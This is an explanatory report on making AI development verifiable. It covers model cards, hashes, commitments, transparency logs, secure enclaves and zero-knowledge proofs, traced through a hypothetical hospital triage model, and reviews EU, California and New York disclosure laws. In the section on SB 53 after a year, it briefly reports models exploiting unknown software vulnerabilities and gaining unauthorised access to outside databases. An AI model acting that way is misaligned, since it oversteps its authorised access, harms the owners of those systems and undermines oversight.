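# Making AI Development Verifiable and Transparent, from Training Data to Deployment

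## What it takes to check a claim about an AI system

Companies that build AI systems make claims about where the training data came from, how the training went, what a model scored on a test, and what happens when something goes wrong. Verifiable AI development is the effort to organise this work so that people outside the company can check such claims against evidence, at every stage from data collection to the system's retirement. It draws on auditing and cryptography, and much of the difficulty is that the evidence is usually private, often for good reasons.

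Transparency means making information about an AI system available to others, whether or not they can confirm it. Verification means checking a claim against evidence beyond the word of the party making it. A company can therefore be very transparent without giving outsiders anything they can verify.

### A model card that nobody can confirm

Many claims about AI systems appear in model cards, short documents in which a developer (the organisation that builds a model) describes the model's intended use, training data, limitations and test results. Google and the model-sharing site Hugging Face both use them. Suppose a card gives an accuracy of 91% on a set of medical cases. To confirm that figure, a reader would need the model, the test cases and the scoring program, and a commercial developer may well release none of them. Without them, the reader can't tell whether the figure came from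 a careful measurement, was a lucky run picked out of thirty, or was made up. As Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Laminator*, developers write the cards themselves, so the reader has to trust the developer.

To check a developer's claim, a reader needs a verification hook, a point in a system or process where an outsider can obtain evidence, rather than a longer model card. Hugging Face offers a simple one. A developer submits a model, and the site computes some metrics and signs the result, so the reader can rely on the site instead of the developer. Duddu and colleagues note that this check is very limited. The site can vouch only for what it can compute, which excludes claims about any dataset too sensitive to hand over. It also cannot confirm that an answer given months later came from the model it measured.

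Verification is also possible with very little transparency. An auditor bound by a confidentiality agreement may read everything but publish only one paragraph. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines auditability as the capacity of a system to undergo systematic, independent evaluation, whether or not the system is transparent or its decisions make sense to a human reader.

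*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose, using 100 indicators. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of the drop may come from rewritten indicators and newly added companies, but six companies that appear in both editions all scored lower, by between 2 points (Amazon) and 37 points (Mistral). More important for checking claims, companies tend to publish evaluation results, but often without the detail an outsider would need to repeat the tests, and no company adequately discloses how far its training data overlaps with the test questions. The index was not designed to check whether published statements are true, so IBM's score of 95, the highest so far, shows only that IBM published nearly everything the indicators cover.

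### Where the idea came from

This line of work goes back to a workshop in San Francisco in April 2019 and the report that followed a year later. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) began with trust in AI and narrowed the subject to verifiable claims, which are statements precise enough to be false and whose likelihood of being true can be judged from evidence and arguments. They objected that AI companies had adopted ethics principles to which no outsider could hold them. People who board a plane, they observed, trust the technologies, laws and institutions that surround the manufacturer rather than its publicity about safety.

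The report recommended ten mechanisms. The four institutional ones were outside audits, "red team" exercises in which people probe a system for ways to misuse it, bounties for finding flaws, and sharing information about incidents. The three software mechanisms were audit trails, tools for interpreting models, and privacy-preserving machine learning. The three hardware mechanisms were secure chips, precise measurement of computing power, and computing power for academics who want to check industry's claims.

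In their 2020 report, Brundage and colleagues also listed examples of claims that developers make, ranging from "We will adhere to the data usage protocols we have specified" to a promise to act in line with society's interests. An outsider with the right records could check the first claim, but it is hard to imagine what records would settle the second. Brundage and colleagues conceded that some important claims cannot be verified at all. Anyone setting up a verification scheme therefore has to start by making the claims specific enough that evidence could count against them.

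The report uses a framework from safety engineering in which an argument links the evidence to the claim. The cryptographic tools described below strengthen the evidence but not the argument. They can secure the record of a test score, but people must still judge whether a good score means that a system is safe for patients.

Since 2020, engineers have developed software and hardware for checking claims about AI systems, and work on institutions has grown into proposals for an auditing profession. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that transparency alone cannot produce well-founded trust in the most capable systems, because many safety details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. They want outside auditors to have deep access to non-public information, and they grade audits by assurance level, meaning how much confidence an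 audit supports.

### Claims along the lifecycle

The lifecycle of an AI system includes data collection, training, evaluation, deployment, and later change or retirement. Each stage involves a different kind of claim. In the table, the deployer is the organisation that uses a model in a product or service, and it may also be the developer.

| Stage | Typical claim | Who makes it | Who wants it checked | Why the evidence is confidential |
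|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | We had the right to use this data, and nobody tampered with it | Developer, data suppliers | People whose data it is, rights holders, regulators | Personal information, licence terms |
| Training | This model came from that data by this procedure | Developer, or a contractor who runs the training | Buyers, regulators, the developer if it hired a contractor | The recipe and the finished model are the company's main assets |
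| Evaluation | The model reached this score on this test | Developer | Buyers, insurers, regulators | Published test questions find their way into training data; results expose weaknesses |
| Deployment | Users get the model that passed the test | Developer or deployer | Users, and the deployer if it rents the model | Model weights, users' queries |
| Change and retirement | We record updates, report incidents and delete what we must | Developer and deployer | Regulators, people whom the system harmed | Users' records, fear of liability |

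*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025), which presents an Intel Labs framework for recording a model's history, describes ways a dishonest party could cheat. Somebody can poison the data by slipping in altered examples so that the model later misbehaves. A contractor can shorten the training or skip steps to save money. A company can serve a smaller model than the one it advertises. According to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025), a customer who reaches the model only over a network may never notice the smaller model, because the quality of a model's answers can be hard to judge by hand.

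Some of the reasons for secrecy in the table's last column are easier for a company to set aside than others. A company can share its training recipe with an auditor under a contract, and such arrangements are common. Brundage and colleagues mention financial auditors, potential acquirers and penetration testers (security specialists who break into a client's systems on request). A company cannot so easily waive a patient's privacy on the patient's behalf. A scheme that works for trade secrets may therefore fail for medical data, so it helps to know from the outset which kind of secret is involved.

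### A triage model for a public health service

In an invented example, a developer takes an open model, which anyone can download, with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers set by training, also called weights). It trains the model further on one million patient records from three hospitals to sort incoming patients by urgency (triage), then sells it to a public health service. The developer runs the model on its own servers, and nurses send it each patient's details over a network. The developer makes five claims.

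1. It obtained the data lawfully.
2. It trained the model as described.
3. The test score it reports is real.
4. The model that answers the nurses is the model that took the test.
5. It reports incidents when they happen.

The claims about training, the test score and the served model are all claims that a program, given certain files, produced a certain result. Technical tools can help a lot in checking claims of this kind. Whether the data is lawful depends instead on agreements, permissions and a legal judgement about them. Here Duddu and colleagues rely on certificates from an outsider whom the checker already trusts, such as a hospital's signed statement that it supplied these records under this agreement. The claim about incidents is true only if none are missing, and it is easy to leave some out of a list that still looks complete.

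The health service cannot resolve any of this by asking to see everything, because the hospitals may be unable to share the records and the developer will not want to hand over the weights. Most of the tools that follow are ways to check something about a file without having it.

### Hashes, signatures and commitments

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file, and any change to the file changes the hash. SHA-256, a common method, always produces a 32-byte hash, even for the triage model, which takes up about 16 billion bytes at two bytes per parameter. If the health service holds the hash of the model that was tested, anyone with access to the model on the server can compute its hash and check whether the two match.

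Matching hashes show that two files are, for all practical purposes, identical, but not what the files contain, who made them or whether they are any good. Hashes also can't show how much a file has changed. Correcting one typing error in one patient record produces a hash that bears no resemblance to the old one, just as replacing half the records would. Compressing a model to make it run faster also changes its hash completely, so comparing hashes will flag honest maintenance as well as fraud.

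A digital signature ties a file to a signer. The signer holds a private key, which is a secret number, and publishes a matching public key. The signer uses the private key to compute a signature for a particular file, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the file. In a sound scheme, according to Balan and colleagues, an attacker who has collected many signed messages still cannot feasibly produce a valid signature for a new one. So when a hospital signs a statement that it supplied 400,000 records, it cannot plausibly deny the statement later, and the developer cannot change the number without invalidating the signature.

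The signature proves only who made the statement, so a hospital that miscounted can still produce a valid signature. It also doesn't show whether the key really belongs to that hospital or whether someone has stolen it. Linking keys to real organisations takes a register or an identity system, and this is one place where digital public infrastructure, meaning shared digital systems run in the public interest, could help.

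A commitment is a published value that fixes a piece of data without revealing it. It must be hiding, meaning that the published value gives away nothing about the data, and binding, meaning that its author cannot later open it to reveal different data. A bare hash is binding but often not hiding. Suppose the developer publishes the hash of its test score before the health service runs its own test. Scores from 0.0 to 100.0 in steps of a tenth have only 1,001 possible values, so anyone could hash them all in an instant and see which one matches. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random number to the score before hashing, then revealing both when it opens the commitment.

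Balan and colleagues think commitments could be useful at several stages. A developer can publicly commit to its training data or its weights and open the commitment only to a regulator. The commitment cannot show that the data behind it is genuine, or that the developer made no other commitments. A developer could privately commit to twenty versions of a model, wait to see which one does best, and disclose only that version's commitment. To prevent this, the health service needs a register that records every commitment as it is made.

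### Transparency logs

A transparency log is a public record that can only be added to, and in which outsiders can detect deletions or changes. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, a June 2026 standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force, describes how to run one for signed statements of any kind. An issuer signs a statement and submits it. The log's operator checks the signature and whether the statement meets the log's published rules, then adds the statement and returns a receipt. Anyone can check the receipt without contacting the log again. If the statement is too large or too sensitive to send, the issuer can register a statement about its hash.

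Such a log usually uses a Merkle tree, a structure that hashes entries in pairs. In a log with eight entries, the operator hashes each entry, then combines the eight hashes in pairs to get four, the four to get two, and the two to get a single hash called the root. Changing any entry changes the root. To prove that the eighth entry is in the log, the operator sends three hashes: the hash of the seventh entry, the hash that covers the fifth and sixth, and the hash that covers the first four. The checker hashes the eighth entry, combines the result with each of the three in turn, and compares the outcome with the published root. If they match, the entry is in the log, and the checker does not need to see the other seven. The IETF standard gives an example with eight entries and three hashes.

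Every doubling of the log adds one level to the tree and therefore one hash to this inclusion proof. Eight is 2³, hence three hashes. One million lies between 2¹⁹ (524,288) and 2²⁰ (1,048,576), so the proof needs about 20:

20 hashes × 32 bytes = 640 bytes

The proof for a log of one million entries is 640 bytes, and for two million entries it is 672 bytes. The hashes of all one million entries would take up 32 million bytes, 50,000 times as much as the proof. Because the proof is so small, a hospital or a patients' group could check a very large log on an ordinary phone.

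An operator might still rewrite an old entry and publish a new root. A consistency proof guards against this by showing that everything under an earlier root is still under the new one, unchanged and in the same order. Anyone who has kept an old root can ask for one. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) gives the proof's maximum length as one hash more than the number of levels in the tree, so 21 hashes for a million entries.

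According to MDN's *Certificate Transparency*, Chrome, Safari and Firefox require website certificates to appear in public logs of this kind. A certificate is a file that lets a browser confirm it has reached the right site. This works because a website's owner can watch the logs and will recognise a certificate that nobody at the company ordered.

The log has weaknesses that matter for AI, though. Laurie and colleagues warn that a dishonest operator can show different versions of the log to different people, so users have to trust the operator or find some way to compare roots with one another. The IETF standard states that an issuer can register false statements, or register some statements and withhold others. In the triage case, the log would stop the developer from quietly rewriting an incident report, and it would expose the twenty private commitments once the health service refused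 any commitment without a receipt. But an incident that the developer never reported would leave no trace in the log. A nurse who saw the incident could check the log and find no entry, but this would be of some use only if the nurse knew that the log existed and had somebody to tell.

### Secure enclaves and attestation

A log records statements about a computation but doesn't show that the computation took place. One way to show this is to run the computation in a secure enclave, a hardware-protected area of a computer that shields data in use and can attest to the code it runs. Many papers call this a trusted execution environment. It is designed to keep out even the machine's owner, who controls the rest of the computer, including the operating system, but attackers have bypassed some of these protections.

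Duddu and colleagues use enclaves to back up model cards with evidence. In the triage test, the developer loads a scoring program, the model and the test cases into an enclave. The hardware computes a hash of the program as it starts. After the program runs, the enclave issues an attestation, which is a signed statement that the program with this hash produced this score when given a model and a test file with these hashes. The signing key traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The health service checks the signature and compares the program's hash with that of a scoring program whose code it has read. It can then be fairly confident that the score came from that program, without having seen the weights or any patient records.

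Reading the code is essential because a hash identifies a program without showing what it does. An attestation also doesn't establish that the test was meaningful. If the test cases were easy, or were in the model's training data, the enclave will still attest to the misleading score. The health service also has to trust the chip manufacturer, and it still needs someone to certify facts that no program can compute, such as where the test records came from.

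Official documents use the word "attestation" in two ways. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2025) quote two American government definitions in a draft of the IETF standard. One concerns signed measurements held in hardware, and the other defines an attestation as a statement that somebody has met specified requirements. A supplier who offers "an attestation" could mean either, which can confuse a buyer.

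### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic proof that a statement is true, and it reveals nothing else. In a well-known illustration, Ana wants to convince Ben, who is colour-blind, that two balls differ in colour. Ben holds them behind his back, either swaps them or leaves them as they are, and shows them again. Ana then says whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, she could only guess, and the chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row would be 1 in 1,048,576. After 20 correct answers, Ben is convinced that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is which colour.

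Proofs about computer programs use much harder mathematics but have the same properties. An honest prover can convince an honest checker of a true statement, a dishonest prover has almost no chance of convincing the checker of a false one, and the checker learns nothing except that the statement is true. In many modern versions, the prover produces one file that anyone can check, with no back-and-forth. For the triage model, the developer would commit to the weights once, then attach a proof to each answer showing that the committed model produced it from that patient's details. The nurses' employer would learn that nobody had substituted a cheaper model, and the weights would stay secret.

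Unlike an enclave, these proofs do not require trust in a chip manufacturer. Some types do require a trusted party to generate the initial public data, however, and all of them take extra computing time. In 2024 Duddu and colleagues cited a figure of 72 seconds to train and prove a single pass of logistic regression, a simple statistical model, over about 262,000 records with 1,024 attributes each. A model of that type has roughly a thousand parameters, and the triage model has nearly eight million times as many. Proofs have been getting faster, so the figure is best read as a starting point for the method. Even faster proofs will cover only the computation, so a proof of correct training would still pass if a hospital's records were wrong or the developer had no right to them.

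Each tool handles one step, and the steps have to be linked. Balan and colleagues describe a pipeline in which the input to every stage is demonstrably the output of the stage before, and in 2025 they knew of no working system that covered all of it. For the triage model, hashes would link the stages. The hash of the records in the hospitals' signed statements has to match the one in the evidence of training. The hash of the finished model has to appear again in the attestation of the test score and alongside the answers that reach the nurses. If one stage leaves no record, a dishonest developer can switch files there, and sound evidence about the stages before and after will not reveal the switch.

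## Finding out what the law requires developers to document and disclose

A checker can link the stages of a pipeline only if someone kept a record of each one, and developers have little reason to keep records that might later embarrass them unless the law requires it. The three laws that matter most for developers of advanced AI are the European Union's AI Act, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. They cover different companies and start on different dates. In July 2026 the EU postponed several of the duties that would help a checker most, so anyone planning a verification scheme should find out early which duties are in force.

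### Turning a duty into a claim

A legal duty is usually too broad to check on its own. A checker also needs to know what record would prove that the developer complied, who may see it, and what result would count as failure.

New York's deadline for reporting incidents is hard to check because the regulator knows when a report arrived, but only the developer knows when the reporting period began. According to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, a developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of determining that one has happened, or of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that one has. Suppose an engineer posts an alarming finding in an internal channel at 9 a.m. on Monday, managers confirm it at 9 a.m. on Thursday, and the company files its report at 9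 a.m. on Friday. The company filed 24 hours after the managers' confirmation but 96 hours after the engineer's message, so the report was late if the message contained enough facts to support a reasonable belief.

The engineer's message and the time it was sent therefore settle the question. If the company can edit its own messages, the checker also needs a reason to trust the recorded time. The company could provide that with little effort by registering a hash of the channel in a transparency log every night.

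The table covers eight duties in the same way. The AI Act classifies a system as high-risk because of what people use it for, or because it is a safety component of a regulated product. A general-purpose model is one that can perform many different tasks. The laws rarely specify which record would prove compliance, so the entries on records and failures are partly suggestions for whoever runs the check.

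| Duty | Record that would prove it | Who may see it | What counts as failure | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: keep technical documentation for a high-risk system | A dated file with the required contents and the hash of the version it describes | National authorities and the bodies that assess products | A required item is missing, or the file describes another version | December 2027 or August 2028 |
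| EU: build automatic logging into a high-risk system | The logs, plus a trial in which a tester triggers known events | Developer and deployer; authorities on request | A triggered event leaves no entry | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU: document a general-purpose model | A current file on training, testing and evaluation results | The EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request | The file is missing, out of date or at odds with the training records | August 2025 |
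| EU: summarise the training content | The published summary and the developer's own list of datasets | Anyone can read the summary; the AI Office can ask for more | There is no summary, or it omits a major source | August 2025 |
| EU: mark AI-generated content | A sample of outputs | Anyone with access to the system and a detector | The outputs carry no machine-readable mark | August 2026; December 2026 for older systems |
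| California: publish a safety framework and follow it | Every dated version, and the results of the tests it promises | Anyone can read the framework; the test results may stay private | The developer skipped a promised test or changed the framework without publishing the change in time | January 2026 |
| New York: report critical safety incidents | Time-stamped internal messages and the regulator's receipt | The state's Department of Financial Services | More than 72 hours passed between them | January 2027 |
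| New York: keep the full text of redacted documents for five years | The full text, and a commitment to it published with the redacted version | The developer; investigators who obtain it | The text is gone or does not match the commitment | January 2027 |

An outsider can check compliance with the marking duty without the developer's help. For most of the other duties, the company holds the records that would show whether it complied, so the public depends on a regulator with the power to request them and the staff to read them.

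### What applies in the EU in December 2026

The EU is phasing in the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The transparency rules, which cover chatbots and AI-generated content, followed in August 2026. Systems already on the market by then had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output.

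The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus, postponed them from 2 August 2026. Systems that are high-risk because of a use listed in Annex III of the Act have until 2 December 2027. Systems that are high-risk because they belong to a regulated product, such as a medical device, have until 2 August 2028. According to the regulation, the dates moved because the technical standards and the national authorities that were supposed to apply them were late.

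The triage model from the invented example could fall under either date, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems for triaging emergency patients, and such software may also be a medical device. A second rule in the omnibus could matter more to the health service. If a high-risk system is on the market before its date, the duties apply only once its design changes significantly. Developers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. So if the health service buys the triage system in early 2027, it might wait more than three years for documentation the law will eventually require. It would do better to have the purchase contract guarantee the documentation, the logs and a right to inspect both.

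### Documentation and logs for high-risk systems

Under Article 11 of the Act, as the omnibus amends it, the developer must draw up technical documentation that demonstrates the system's compliance and gives authorities the information they need to assess it. The developer therefore has to argue that the system complies and support that argument, so specifications alone would not be enough. Small and medium-sized companies, and those somewhat larger, may use a simplified form, which the assessment bodies must accept.

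The European Commission's text of *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, with a level of traceability that suits its purpose. This leaves open how much detail to record. A triage system could log only that it ran at 14:05, or it could log the model version, the patient's details, the answer and whether the nurse overruled it. An investigator would need the fuller record to reconstruct a mistake.

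Deployers must keep the logs for at least six months, according to *Record-Keeping*, a set of draft compliance notes from the company BAUER GROUP. That is a short time in medicine. If the system makes an error about a patient in January and the patient complains in September, the hospital may already have lawfully deleted the log entry.

The omnibus also changes what developers can expect from their suppliers. The developer of a high-risk system and the supplier of a model inside it must agree in writing on the information and technical access the developer needs to comply. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. The triage developer could find this agreement hard to get, because it downloaded its model and may never have spoken to the people who made it.

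### General-purpose models

The Commission's guidelines, as PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* relays them, count a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10²³ FLOP. A FLOP is one arithmetical operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 53*, the developer of such a model must:

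- keep technical documentation on its training, testing and evaluation results, and give it to the authorities on request;
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits;
- have a policy for complying with copyright law, including respect for owners who have reserved their rights;
- publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the training content, on a template from the AI Office, the Commission unit that supervises these models.

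The minimum contents of the documentation depend on the model's size and risk, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI*. Article 53 lets the Commission prescribe how developers measure and calculate some entries, so that the documentation is comparable and verifiable. Without a common method, two developers could honestly report very different figures for the same training run.

Open-source developers who publish their model's weights, architecture and usage information do not have to provide the technical documentation or the information for companies that build on the model, unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. They still need the copyright policy and the public summary, which may be the only two documents the Act requires for the triage system's open model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, companies that modify a model, as the triage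 developer does by training it further, do not automatically take on all of the original developer's obligations.

The training-content summary is the only one of these documents that Article 53 requires developers to publish, and it is hard for outsiders to verify. A newspaper that recognises its articles in a model's answers can look for a matching source in the summary. If it finds none, it has grounds for a complaint, though the model might have been trained on a copy from another site. Nobody can confirm that a summary is complete without the developer's training records.

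Developers may use a code of practice to demonstrate that they comply until the EU publishes a harmonised standard (a technical standard with official legal standing). A developer that follows a harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity, which means that the authorities assume at the outset that it complies. According to the omnibus, codes of practice have limited legal effect and create no such presumption. Signing a code is therefore a promise, useful mainly because a checker can use the code to decide what to ask about. A developer that neither adheres to an approved code nor follows a standard has to show the Commission some other adequate means of compliance.

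These obligations began in 2025, but the Commission gained the power to investigate and fine only on 2 August 2026, according to Soares's *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026). It can now request documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and order corrections. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so a missing document for one of them is not yet a violation.

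When a company builds a system on its own general-purpose model, the omnibus generally gives the AI Office stronger powers, including to enter offices, copy records, question staff and order the company to retain data. The Office has also opened a secure channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build on somebody else's model, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Both groups may notice things that developers never document.

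### California and New York

SB 53, which California Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, is the first American state law aimed at potentially catastrophic risks from advanced AI, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, the year before. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes SB 53 as an attempt to turn years of voluntary corporate commitments into something the public can monitor and the state can enforce.

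New York adopted most of California's structure when it amended the RAISE Act in March 2026. Both laws apply to frontier developers, which train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, a thousand times the EU's threshold for a general-purpose model. The heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers, those that also have annual revenue of at least $500 million. New York's law doesn't cover companies that only use, host or build on other people's models. The triage developer, which has an 8-billion-parameter model and works with three hospitals, has no duties under either law.

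A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. New York defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage, for example by helping somebody build a biological weapon. The framework must explain how the developer decides that a model has become dangerous, how it secures unreleased weights, and how it manages risks from using the model internally. The developer must review the framework every year. According to Enterprise AI World's *California Becomes First State to Pass Landmark AI Regulation into Law*, it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Old versions are valuable because comparing them with later ones shows how the company's promises have changed.

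Developers must also publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. For smaller frontier developers in New York, the report needs little more than a website address, a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions. These developers could complete the report without saying anything about safety. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved.

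The two laws differ more on incidents and enforcement.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | None in Davis Wright Tremaine's account |
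| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million at first, up to $3 million for later violations |
| Who can update the rules | The legislature, on the Department of Technology's recommendation | The Department of Financial Services |

California's 15-day deadline gives a company time to investigate before it reports, while New York's 72-hour deadline will bring in earlier, rougher reports that the company can amend. But the definition of an incident probably matters more than the deadline. New York lists the theft of a model's weights and the loss of control of a model as separate types of incident, but an event counts as either type only if it results in death or injury. A company whose weights leaked without hurting anybody could truthfully say it had no incident of that type.

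The transparency log cannot reveal an incident that nobody entered. Whistleblower protection helps with this problem, because the only evidence that a report is missing is often an engineer who knows about it. New York will at least let members of the public report incidents, though they rarely see what happens inside a laboratory.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the legislature removed a power for the Attorney General to update the law's definitions, so changes have to go back to lawmakers. New York's regulator can write rules "as needed", so the details there may change faster. President Trump has ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome, and Davis Wright Tremaine expects the California and New York laws to be prime targets. A scheme that depends on either law needs a way to get the same records by contract.

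### SB 53 after a year

*Trust but Verify* (November 2026), by Scott Singer and colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment and elsewhere, looks at what California has to decide now that SB 53 is law. It describes SB 53 as a response to a dilemma about evidence, in which regulating too early may entrench policies that don't work and waiting may leave people exposed. The law lets companies design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose the evidence, and gives government bodies a role in verifying it.

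The case for collecting that evidence has grown stronger in the year since the law passed. Singer and colleagues report that models have found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to outside databases, risks that had been hypothetical. They expect such incidents to become more frequent and more serious.

They also find that much of the law's effect depends on choices California has yet to make, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed a framework has to be, and how officials should sort through incident reports. They want the state to build its capacity to evaluate models, make sure enough information about serious incidents reaches the government, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. The "verify" half of the formula is therefore still unfinished. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party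 AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) surveys several American proposals that would add assessment by outsiders.

Singer and colleagues are close to their subject, which has advantages and drawbacks. One co-author now works at Anthropic and another at the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. One of the study's advisers has moved to OpenAI. Still, their view that SB 53 is a critical first step seems to be gaining support elsewhere. New York and Illinois have followed California's model, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as signs of an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks.

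### Consumer law reaches the same records

American officials can also obtain a developer's records without any law about AI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. On 30 September 2026, *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reported that the agency was investigating the two companies, amid scrutiny of security incidents they had not previously disclosed.

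Two weeks later the FTC sent both companies civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena for gathering evidence before a possible lawsuit, Curi (2026) reported for Axios in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026) relays the details, which Axios got from a person familiar with the investigation. Each demand is more than 50 pages long and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. The FTC also planned to question executives about their products.

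The FTC can verify a company's claims by comparing its marketing materials with its incident records. If a company advertises its model as secure, for example, its incident records may contradict that. The FTC can do this even if no statute requires the company to publish a framework, and even if the company is well below California's thresholds for computing power and revenue.

A subpoena can only obtain records that exist, though. If a company never recorded when its staff learned of a breach, there is no timeline to subpoena, but a duty to document would have required the company to keep one. The evidence also goes to the FTC, not the public, and a demand for documents doesn't mean the FTC has found that anyone broke the law.

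### How much developers disclose now

The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives a rough baseline for these laws. For the latest edition, from December 2025, the team scored each company's flagship model, such as OpenAI's o3 or Meta's Llama 4. Seven companies submitted their own transparency reports and the team compiled reports for the other six, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*. Mistral, whose score fell the most, was among those six, so its score may have dropped partly because it didn't submit a report.

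Stanford University (2025) divides the scores behind the average of 40 out of 100 into three groups, with the leaders at around 75, a middle group at around 35 and the rest at around 15. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues recorded an average of 37 in October 2023, and it rose to 58 in 2024 before falling almost back to where it began. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, and the revised indicators probably don't account for the whole fall.

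Wan and colleagues found that companies disclose least about their training data, the computing power they used and what happens after release. Checkers most need records on these same subjects. On the indicators about how a model was built, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* gives the four companies that sell mainly to other businesses about five times as many points, on average, as the rest. This may be because business customers ask more questions before they sign. If so, a public health service has more leverage than a member of the public, and should use it when it buys AI.

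The scores are weak evidence of whether the new laws work. When the index appeared, the EU's duties for general-purpose models had applied for only four months and nobody could enforce them, and SB 53 had not yet taken effect. Even perfect compliance might not raise the average score much, because the technical documentation that the EU requires goes to the authorities, and the index counts only what companies make public.

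### Paper compliance

Critics of disclosure duties object that companies will produce the documents and change nothing else. The weakest requirements, such as New York's basic transparency report, make this easy, but it can also happen with a much more technical duty like logging. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that current logs of inputs, outputs, timestamps and errors are not enough where people and AI systems work together, because many serious failures come from confusion about who was responsible or from oversight that nobody really exercised. In the triage case, the log might show that a nurse approved every recommendation, but not that she had four seconds for each and had stopped reading them.

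Defenders of disclosure reply that a document gives a regulator evidence to use against the company. New York will prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and large developers may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their own frameworks. The retention rule requires developers to keep any redacted text for five years, so investigators can later find out whether a company blacked out a trade secret or a bad result. The EU's omnibus goes further in one respect, because a company under the AI Office's supervision may decline the Office's simple request for information but risks a fine if it gives a misleading answer.

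The effect of a disclosure requirement depends partly on the size of the fine for breaking it. For a company with annual revenue of $10 billion, New York's maximum fine of $3 million is 0.03% of revenue, while the EU's maximum of 3% would be $300 million. The New York fine would be a negligible expense for such a company, though the resulting publicity and lawsuits might still hurt it.

Liability for false statements also works only when a statement is specific enough to be proved false. Suppose one company's framework promises "appropriate testing before release", and another's promises to run a named set of hacking tests at least 14 days before every release and to hold back any model that scores above 20%. A regulator could use the test records to show that the second company had lied. The first company would be safe whatever it did, because its promise doesn't say what testing is appropriate.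 Unless regulators set a minimum level of detail, the threat of liability may therefore push companies towards vaguer promises. California has yet to decide how specific a framework must be, and this risk makes that one of the most important decisions it has left.

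## Recording where the data and the model came from

A regulator can test a company's promises, vague or specific, only against records made at the time. For data and models, the most useful record is the provenance record, a signed account of where a dataset or model came from and what the developer did to it. Linked provenance records make up a model's lineage. In the triage example, a checker could follow the lineage from the model that answers the nurses back to the three hospitals without seeing any patient's details.

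### Building the chain

The triage developer has to start before training, because it can't reliably reconstruct most of this information later. The procedure has six steps.

1. Fingerprint each dataset. Each hospital hashes its file of patient records before sending it, and the developer checks the hash on arrival.
2. Record the source and the licence. Each hospital signs a statement giving the hash, the number of records, the agreement that covers them and the uses it permits. For the open model, the developer notes where it downloaded the files, their hash and their licence.
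3. Sign each transformation. Whenever the developer cleans, merges, trains or compresses something, it signs a record of what went in, which program ran and what came out.
4. Link each record to the ones before it. A new record contains the hashes of its inputs' records as well as the hashes of the inputs themselves. With only the data's hash, somebody could later pair the same data with a different agreement.
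5. Publish the links in a transparency log, as hashes, so that the agreements stay private.
6. Let a verifier trace the chain back from the finished model.

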